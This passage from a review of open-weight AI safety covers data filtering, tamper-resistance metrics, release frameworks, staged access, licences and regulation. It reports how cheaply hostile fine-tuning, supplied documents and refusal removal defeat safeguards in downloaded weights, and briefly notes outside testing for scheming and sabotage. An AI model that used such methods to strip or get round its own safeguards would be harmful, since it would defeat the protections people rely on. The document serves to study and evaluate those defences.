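*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trains on some of the dangerous documents that filtering discards, using them as negative examples. Glarou and Jaggi also used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous material, and removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them.

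They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table shows the results for models with about 1 billion parameters. The middle column shows how much worse, before the attack, each model was on medical questions than the unfiltered model, measured by the probability it assigned to the correct answers.

| Defence | Added loss on medical questions | Tokens needed to undo it |
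|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering tokens | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

With suppression, the attack took about 20 times as long as it did with document filtering alone. This advantage grew with model size, from 3 times in a model with 113 million parameters. Unlearning after pretraining showed no such growth.

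Both amounts of text are still small, however. At the average length of the papers in the WMDP-Bio attack, 0.10 million tokens is about 16 papers and 2.09 million is about 335. When the researchers continued the attack, the suppressed model also lost its lead over the token-filtered one on medical questions. They pretrained each model only once, and all the models were far smaller than current agents. Suppression is a promising addition to filtering, but so far the attack remains easy even with it.

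### Why filtering results conflict

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models withstood 300 million tokens of hostile training, while Glarou and Jaggi found that 0.10 million tokens were enough to undo a filter. Much of this difference probably comes from how they measured recovery. Glarou and Jaggi considered the filter undone once the model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, and a model can get a long way towards that by learning the vocabulary and style of such papers. O'Brien and colleagues used exam questions, which require particular facts. Their unfiltered model was also much larger and had been trained on over 25 times as much text, so an attacker had to restore more knowledge to match it.

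The same explanation fits the results of Rathi and Radford, who also measured how well their models predicted medical text. In their largest models, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, far less than the tenfold advantage on the exam. Undoing token removal took 13 times as many as undoing RMU.

The effect of filtering also depends on what is removed. Filtering out toxic text has not reliably made models harder to corrupt, and some models trained that way were easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge found in only a small share of documents, such as how a particular virus behaves, but not on tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help a criminal, because a model needs no special facts to behave in these ways. This is a guess that fits the existing results, and they did not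 test it directly.

A finding about refusals supports the same conclusion. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions, and the model trained without medical tokens learned to do so about twice as reliably as the unfiltered one, apparently because it could distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text doesn't provide this cue because it mostly consists of ordinary words. The cue is also crude, since the filtered models were poor at distinguishing one branch of medicine from another.

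Filtering broader areas out of the training data also seems to help. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole field of science can produce a durable safeguard, while removing a niche topic within a field has not. The remaining documents on neighbouring topics may teach most of what the filter was meant to remove. Removing only some of the relevant data does little, as OpenAI found when it cut back on some biology data for gpt-oss.

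Some real cases, such as Evo 2, are hard to interpret because they lack a baseline. An engineer partly reversed this genetic model's filter over a weekend. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the lost ability the engineer recovered.

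### Why hacking skill is hard to remove

Filtering suits biology because most users of a coding agent would never notice that it knew little about dangerous viruses. It suits hacking less well because the skills needed to break into software are also needed to repair it, and users would notice at once if the agent couldn't program. For example, a bug-fixing agent may start by reproducing the fault, and if the fault is a security flaw, reproducing it is also the first step of an attack.

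The experiments with medicine show that removing one subject also damages related ones. In the largest model that Glarou and Jaggi trained with suppression, the added loss was 4.09 on medical questions, 0.59 on biology and 0.16 on general subjects. A developer might accept slightly worse performance on biology in order to remove medicine. But the subject closest to hacking is ordinary programming, which is the main thing customers want from the model.

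Bengio and colleagues describe the same conflict between safety and commercial value, and Casper and colleagues list filtering out hacking skill as an open question. None of the filtering experiments described here attempted it. A narrower filter might remove working attack code and instructions for particular kinds of malware while leaving general programming alone. That could hinder a beginner who wants a ready-made attack, but it would also hinder defenders, such as the Hugging Face staff who needed a model to interpret real attack code.

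A narrow filter would also have the problem that it only removes text from the training data, while an agent can learn to hack from its own successful attempts as well. The shortage of good data that might slow an attacker in biology therefore hardly exists in hacking.

The most durable safeguard available for open-weight agents addresses dangers that depend on rare facts but does almost nothing about those that depend on general skill.

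### Looking up what the model never learned

An agent with a browser may not need to remember a fact it can look up. O'Brien and colleagues tested part of this problem. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from summaries of scientific papers on biological threats. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the summary and trivial with it. Models trained on filtered data did well when the prompt included the summary.

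This shows that a filtered model can understand and use dangerous information it is given, but not that it could find the information itself. The test supplied the right passage and involved no search engine. A real agent would have to think of useful search terms, recognise which of many documents mattered, notice errors and combine several sources into a plan. People who know a field are better at searching it, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of language models, but they knew of no direct test in large ones. Filtering may therefore still hold an agent back, especially when the information is hard to find in print.

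Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them fail the questions even when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The two defences complement each other, since filtering removes knowledge from the model and circuit breaking interferes with its use of information in the prompt. But every defence failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the passage, which anyone who has downloaded the weights can easily do.

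### Measuring resistance over a whole attack

Researchers often test a defended model before and after an attack, but the two scores don't measure how long the defence held. Suppose two models both answer dangerous questions after 500 steps of hostile training. If one began answering them at step 50 and the other at step 400, the second was far more resistant, yet their before-and-after scores could be identical.

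A good score before the attack can be misleading about how hard a defence is to undo. In the table above, the model treated with RMU looked worse at medicine than the one with suppression, but its defence took a fourteenth as many tokens to undo. Among Glarou and Jaggi's smallest models, one version of suppression added 10.99 to the loss on medical text and another added only 0.47, yet the two took almost the same amount of fine-tuning to undo. Nearly all of the extra loss disappeared in the first few steps of fine-tuning.

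Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose to measure the model throughout the attack. They test it every 100 steps and compute

TRI = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ S(t) · C(t) dt

where TRI stands for tamper resistance integral and T is the length of the attack, here 500 steps. S(t) is the share of WMDP-Bio questions the model gets wrong at step t, and C(t) is its average score on three tests of general ability. (Their own formula leaves out the division by T, but their scores make sense only as averages.) Multiplying S by C means that a model can't do well by becoming useless.

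In an invented example, two models keep a general score of 0.6 throughout, and S falls from 0.75 to 0.45 in both, so comparing only the endpoints would rate them equal. But the TRI is 0.43 for the first model, whose S drops between steps 400 and 500, and 0.29 for the second, whose S drops within the first 100 steps.

The results for TAR show why general ability belongs in the formula. Averaged over the attack, the TAR-treated version of Llama 3 had a high safety score of 0.917, which means it got over 90% of the questions wrong. A model guessing at random among four answers would get only 75% wrong and score 0.75, so the TAR-treated model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Its general score of 0.144 suggests the same. Its TRI was the lowest of the 11 models tested, at 0.145 in the main results and 0.161 elsewhere in the paper.

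The other rankings deserve less weight. Llama 3 with latent adversarial training scored 0.321, just ahead of Llama 3.1 without it, at 0.316. Changing how many examples the attack used per step shifted Llama 3.1's score by 0.022, more than four times that lead, and each test had only 100 questions. The top model, Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini, had no special defence. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully chosen training data may explain its score, but a model can also score well because it is good at general questions and never knew much about biology.

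An average also doesn't measure what matters to an attacker, who can stop when the model is most useful and may not care if it has lost unrelated knowledge, such as philosophy, by then. The resources needed to reach a given level of dangerous ability are a more informative measure of risk, provided the test attack continues until the model reaches that level. After an attack of 500 steps, evaluators can't distinguish a defence that would fail at step 600 from one that would last for 10,000.

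### What a convincing defence would have to show

People who gain nothing if a defence succeeds should test it, because inventors have often overestimated their own defences. They should tune the attack to each model, as the filtering researchers did when they searched for the learning rate that undid each defence fastest. Besides fine-tuning, they should try pruning, merging with other models and compression, which Casper and colleagues list among the changes that can weaken safety. Researchers have hardly tested tamper-resistant models against these changes. Testers should also be free to combine methods, since fine-tuning and supplied text together defeated defences that had survived one or the other.

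Testers should keep attacking until the defence fails, then report how much data, computing and expert time that took. Resistance to an attack that cost $30 is weak evidence that a safeguard is robust. Testers should judge failure by whether the modified model can perform a harmful task that matters, or a safe substitute for one, rather than by whether it can predict a certain kind of text.

A test of data filtering for agents needs to include tools, so researchers could give a filtered and an unfiltered agent the same live search engine and the same long research tasks on a harmless subject that the filter had removed from the training data. If the filtered agent did about as well, filtering would offer little protection against anyone with an internet connection. If it did much worse, knowing a subject in advance would matter even when the facts are online. Both agents would also have to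 fix bugs and use tools equally well, and the filtered agent would have to still lack knowledge of the subject after further training on ordinary agent trajectories.

It is also unclear how well filtering works in much larger models. The largest filtered model in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as GLM-5.3. Larger models may learn more from the few dangerous documents that get past a filter, or may need fewer examples to learn the filtered material later. Rathi and Radford found that filtering kept more medical knowledge out of larger models, but that undoing any of the defences took a smaller share of the original training effort as models grew.

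Finally, even an excellent filter prevents little misuse while an attacker can download a model of similar ability without one.

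## How release is decided and what can be done outside the weights

Attackers can eventually remove any safeguard in the weights, so the decision to publish is a developer's last firm control over a model. Developers who explain this decision usually rely on marginal risk. By January 2025, Bengio and colleagues saw broad agreement that open models should be judged this way, in comparison with closed models and other existing technologies.

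### How small steps add up

Suppose the best public model scores 40 on a test of 100 hacking tasks. Every developer publishes a model only if it scores at most 5 points above the best one already public.

| Release | Score | Gain over the previous best | Gain since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | – | – |
| A | 44 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 49 | 5 | 9 |
| C | 53 | 4 | 13 |
| D | 58 | 5 | 18 |
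| E | 62 | 4 | 22 |

All five releases follow the rule, but attackers end up with a model that solves 62 tasks instead of 40. If five companies made one release each, each could truthfully say it had added very little.

A fixed ceiling would prevent this. If nobody could publish a model that scored above 55, release D would not happen. But a ceiling works badly once someone has broken it. If D is already public, another company that withholds a model scoring 58 protects almost no one. Developers therefore need the marginal comparison to judge whether withholding their own model would help, and the ceiling to show everyone when the total has become dangerous, even if no single developer caused it.

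Equal gains in score can also differ in importance. The 4 points between D and E might include the one skill that attackers had lacked, such as turning a known flaw into a working attack. Two models with the same score can also pose different risks if only one of them runs on a laptop. Thinking Machines, the American company behind the open-weight model Inkling, accepts this point in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It considers a finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities important but not sufficient, and also asks whether the model makes harmful abilities easier to use.

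### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

The most detailed scheme for these decisions is the one that Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026. They adapted an earlier framework for advanced AI in general, which assumed that the developer would keep control of the model. They judge a release on four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment:** where and how people will run the model. With open weights, this could be a hospital, a bank or a private machine that no one oversees.
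- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and groups with resources like the developer's own.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model makes possible. For open weights, this means the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it by further training.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through better computer security or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

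The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates. A model crosses the threshold when that risk exceeds what society can absorb, which depends on resilience.

Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight models should reach a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than closed ones, because a closed model's provider can catch some misuse before it does harm. An open release reaches all four kinds of user at once, and the professional team can remove the safeguards on the ordinary user's behalf.

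The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish a green-zone model if the risk is acceptable even for versions that others have modified for harm. A red-zone model stays unpublished. Open weights cause the most difficulty in the yellow zone, because the general framework relies there on identity checks on users, limits on the service's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where customers deploy the model. None of these works on a downloaded copy. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend staged release, access for vetted users only, or a hosted service while the developer decides whether to release the weights. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the only measures still available are outside the model.

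They also want developers to repeat their tests after any material change to the training data, the training methods or the model's use of tools. For example, safety results for GLM-5.2 would have been a poor guide to GLM-5.3, even though Z.ai built both on the same base model. In the company's own tests on ExploitGym, a set of 869 hacking tasks, the number solved within six hours rose from 39 to 130. Z.ai acknowledges in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability grew faster than it had expected.

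The framework leaves a lot to judgement, so two honest developers could apply it to the same model and reach opposite decisions. Tse and colleagues don't specify how much lower the threshold for open models should be, and they recommend weighing the four dimensions together instead of setting a test for each.

Resilience is an especially hard criterion to apply. A wealthy country might be ready for a model while a poorer one is not, but the weights reach both on the same day. A cautious developer would have to judge resilience by the least prepared places the model will reach, so it might publish very little.

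The framework also calls for less testing the further a model trails the best closed models. If closed models improve quickly, an open model can qualify for lighter testing without becoming any less dangerous.

### What developers report having tested

Developers' own reports vary widely, even among those who take the risk seriously.

| | gpt-oss (August 2025) | Inkling (July 2026) | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) |
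|---|---|---|---|
| Tested with refusals removed | Yes | Yes | Not reported in the model card |
| Extra training in harmful skills | Yes, in biology and hacking | Not reported | Hacking practice was part of its normal training |
| Outside testers | SecureBio, with other experts reviewing the method | Four organisations | Vetted security partners |
| Models used for comparison | Open and closed for biology, one closed model for hacking | Existing open models | Seven open and closed models, on ability only |

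Thinking Machines comes closest to OpenAI's approach. The company ran its own tests and gave four outside groups early access. Among them, FAR.AI looked for dangerous biological, chemical and hacking abilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The company also trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests. These versions did about as well on dangerous tasks as existing open models, so the company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

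That test covers an attacker who removes refusals, but not one who also trains the model in a harmful skill. The company also reasoned that comparable or stronger models were already public. The next developer can now say the same about Inkling, so the result becomes less reassuring over time. Willison (2026) notes in *Inkling* that the model card released with the weights on 16 July was much shorter than those American labs usually publish. The fuller account of the tests followed two weeks later, too late for outsiders to influence the decision.

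Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 lists scores on 16 benchmarks but no safety tests. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.ai, say worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning is necessary before release. They rightly cite GLM-5.3 as a good example of staged access, but its published record does not meet their standard for testing. Their framework came out three months after the model, however, so Z.ai's next release will be a fairer test of whether the company follows it.

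Other developers have disclosed less. *Beyond the Binary* reports that Meta published its Llama 4 models in 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Nearly all had a model card, and about three-quarters of the cards mentioned safety, but often only with a general warning that the model might produce harmful content and no account of how anyone had tested it. A model's popularity was almost unrelated to how thorough its documentation was. The amount of safety information depended mainly on which company had made the model.

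### Staged access

Thinking Machines proposes that a developer release a model's weights last, if at all. The developer would first give a growing group of users hosted access, let vetted defenders fine-tune the model on the developer's computers, and let vetted safety researchers examine its internal workings.

For some models, developers could offer hosted fine-tuning instead of releasing the weights. Customers can adapt the model with their own data and training methods, while the provider can still monitor them and cut them off. But customers can't run the model offline or keep their data on their own machines, and they depend on the provider. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it benefits if developers choose hosted fine-tuning over open weights.

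GLM-5.3 is the best-known recent case of staged release. eWeek reports that Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said it was the first time, to his knowledge, that a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights. When Z.ai announced the model, it also opened a public ledger of 2,436 weaknesses that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. Axios reports that more than 1,000 were of critical or high severity.

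Z.ai's two-week delay left time to find serious mistakes in the model's safeguards, but not to repair thousands of flaws and get the fixes to all the software's users. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 could use it to search the same projects for flaws. The delay would have protected more people if Z.ai had tied the release to repairs, for instance by waiting until maintainers had fixed most of the critical flaws.

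Özcan and colleagues suggest letting only verified users download the weights of some advanced models. The developer would then know who had a copy, which might deter careless sharing. But any approved user could leak the weights or have them stolen, and one leak would have much the same effect as a public release. This kind of access is therefore safer when fewer users are approved, such as ten research groups rather than ten thousand companies.

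### Licences

A licence sets the legal terms on which people may use a model. Few licences for open-weight models do much to limit misuse. Of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined, 61.4% had a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which lets people use the model for almost anything. Only 21.2% had a policy listing forbidden uses. Alibaba has such a policy for its Qwen models but doesn't mention it in their model cards, so many users may never learn that it exists.

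Kimi K3 has a stricter licence than most open-weight models, but its restrictions are commercial. Moonshot AI requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access to the model and, together with its affiliates, has revenue above $20 million over 12 months. Commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". The licence addresses misuse only by requiring users to obey the law.

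The revenue clause could still help with safety indirectly. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* points out that almost every cloud company that resells models earns more than $20 million, so Moonshot will have to negotiate with nearly all of them. Moonshot could use those agreements to require identity checks or monitoring, though the public licence doesn't commit it to doing so.

noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that a company selling access to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model must pass a Z.ai security review if its revenue exceeds $10 billion a year. The requirement covers only the largest cloud companies, which probably have the best security already. A small service such as Abliteration.ai, which sells a version of GLM-5.3 that no longer refuses requests, would be far below the limit.

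A licence's ban on harmful uses is difficult to enforce. These licences rest on copyright, and it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) adds that a developer may be unable to sue someone who got the model from another licensee. A separate policy on a website is even weaker, because American courts are often unwilling to enforce terms that a user never clearly accepted. A developer also has to discover a violation before it can act.

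Licences influence companies that have something to lose in a lawsuit, and they can give a sharing site a reason to remove a model. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that Hugging Face cited a licence term when it removed models related to Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023. A criminal running a private copy has little reason to worry about a lawsuit or a removal.

### Sharing sites and cloud companies

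Once a developer has published the weights, the companies that distribute and run them have more control than the developer. A sharing site can check who uploads a model, require a test for dangerous abilities, and remove altered copies, although Hugging Face's current policy leaves many altered copies online. Removal mainly deters casual users, since copies already downloaded keep working.

Cloud companies matter most for the largest models because few people own enough hardware to run them. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* makes this point about Moonshot's model. A law could require cloud companies to verify customers who rent that much hardware and to keep records for investigators.

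California came close to passing such a law in 2024, but the governor vetoed the bill, SB 1047. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the bill would have made cloud companies monitor customers' AI development, which led to fears of surveillance. It would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and critics asked how anyone could do that with open weights.

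Identity checks would intrude less than reading customers' data, but a cloud company that sees someone renting 64 processors still wouldn't know whether they are repairing software or attacking it. Checks would mainly deter people who don't want their names on record, and help the police after an attack. They would miss attackers who use stolen accounts, rent processors in countries without such rules, own their hardware, or use one of the many smaller models that run on a single machine.

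### Tracing derivative models

Tracing can help a sharing site find altered and renamed copies of a dangerous model. Tse and colleagues describe several methods. One is to infer a model's origin by comparing its weights with those of known models. Developers can also hide a recognisable signal in the weights, or train the model to respond in a particular way to a secret prompt, so that they can identify copies. A watermark in the model's output, such as a slight preference for certain words, can link text to the model that produced it.

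A skilled person can defeat these methods with some effort. Even a perfect method would identify only the model, not the person using it. If investigators found that an attacker had used GLM-5.3, they would still have many downloads to consider, since Hugging Face counted 410,074 in one month. The model's page there listed only 40 derivatives, but that list leaves out copies that people alter and keep to themselves, and no one else can inspect the weights of those copies.

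Tracing would still be useful for measuring misuse. If police and security companies could reliably tell which model an attacker had used, they could begin to compare the harm done with open and closed models. Tracing would also help honest developers. Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" on which an uploader would list the models and artificial data that a new model came from. A company could then check whether a flaw in one model affects others built on it. Uploaders could lie on the card, but comparing the weights might expose them.

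### Stronger defences in society

Defences outside AI don't depend on knowing which model an attacker used. A company that makes synthetic DNA can refuse an order for part of a dangerous virus whether the customer got help from an open model, a closed one or a textbook. A software update that fixes a flaw stops attacks on that flaw, whoever found it. In August 2026, according to Axios, researchers at the security company Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government had used open-source AI agents. Defenders can act against such an attack without any developer's permission or help.

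Open models can help with these defences. Z.ai offers to scan open-source projects for flaws. Thinking Machines notes that the winners of a US government competition in automated software repair had fine-tuned a model to find and fix flaws. Defenders can adapt an open model to their own systems without revealing those systems to a provider.

But defences take time to build, and each has gaps. DNA screening fails if one supplier doesn't take part, and a software update protects only the people who install it. Some harms, such as fraud against one person, have no single point where anyone could block them. Developers who count on society's defences when deciding whether to publish a model should check that those defences are already in place where the model could do damage, not just planned.

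### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act is more lenient towards open models, within limits. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Developers are exempt if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and information on how to use it, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

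The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters active for each token, times the number of training tokens. Inkling has 41 billion active parameters and its developer trained it on 45 trillion tokens, which gives

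6 × (41 × 10⁹) × (45 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵.

By this rough estimate, Inkling is just over the European limit but far below the 10²⁶ operations at which California's law on advanced AI begins to apply.

Some of the European duties fit open weights poorly. Protecting weights from theft is pointless once they are public, and a developer can report only the incidents it hears about. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the EU's voluntary code of practice recognises this monitoring problem and emphasises safeguards before release and warnings to later users more.

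Someone who changes a model substantially can become responsible for it under the Act. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold for this: a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the most dangerous change would usually fall below the threshold. But the threshold also spares a company that trains a model on its own bug fixes from taking on all the original developer's duties.

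China has proposed export controls that could affect releases by its leading open-weight developers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the October draft covers 23 AI technologies. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The controls would therefore not affect the published versions of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, but they might give the government a say over new models before release. The government could use that power to prevent misuse or to keep valuable technology in China, and the draft doesn't specify which takes priority.

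The United States has no federal law on advanced AI models, but members of Congress have put forward three serious proposals: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. The version introduced in July would have required developers to plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent bodies (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

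A regulator that can block a model before release has the same power over open and closed developers. A regulator that can act only after harm appears can make a company switch off a closed model, but it can't recall an open one. Tam, in *United States*, notes that some congressional proposals include ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems. These would work on hosted copies of an open model but not on copies people run privately.

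State laws mostly require developers to be transparent. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and a New York law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These laws could improve the uneven reporting on pre-release tests, but developers still decide whether to release a model's weights.

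### Whether rules would only bind the careful

Critics object that careful developers will follow the rules while careless ones publish anyway. How serious this is depends on who is ahead and by how much. If the leading open-weight developer is four months ahead of its nearest rival, it can delay public access to a model's abilities by about four months by withholding the model. With a lead of only a week, withholding it achieves almost nothing, but publishing it also adds little risk. Restraint therefore matters most for the developer in the lead, and a rule that imposed the same requirements on everyone would burden the others heavily for little benefit.

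Strict rules in one country could also push users towards models from another. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so American rules that delayed only American releases would probably increase the use of Chinese ones. The EU partly avoids this by applying its rules to any company that offers a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Regulators can enforce these rules against companies that do business in Europe, but have little power over a foreign developer with no European customers or over people who download its model privately.

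Commercial motives add to the suspicion. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe accepts that many people at closed-model companies sincerely fear the risks, but points out that cheap open models also threaten those companies' business. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave critics an example in August when he responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that such models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that such alarm may exceed the threat, because the older Kimi K3 never carried out the most serious kind of attack in a government test. However, GLM-5.3 did produce such attacks when Anthropic tested it.

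Thinking Machines and Z.ai both publish open models, and both support testing before release and staged access, even though these can delay their products. They may also profit from the delay, because customers who want the model early have to use the developer's paid service. A better check on motives is whether a proposed rule would also apply to closed models with the same abilities, and whether an open-weight developer could satisfy it with good evidence. A rule that met neither condition would protect closed companies from competition whether or not it made anyone safer.
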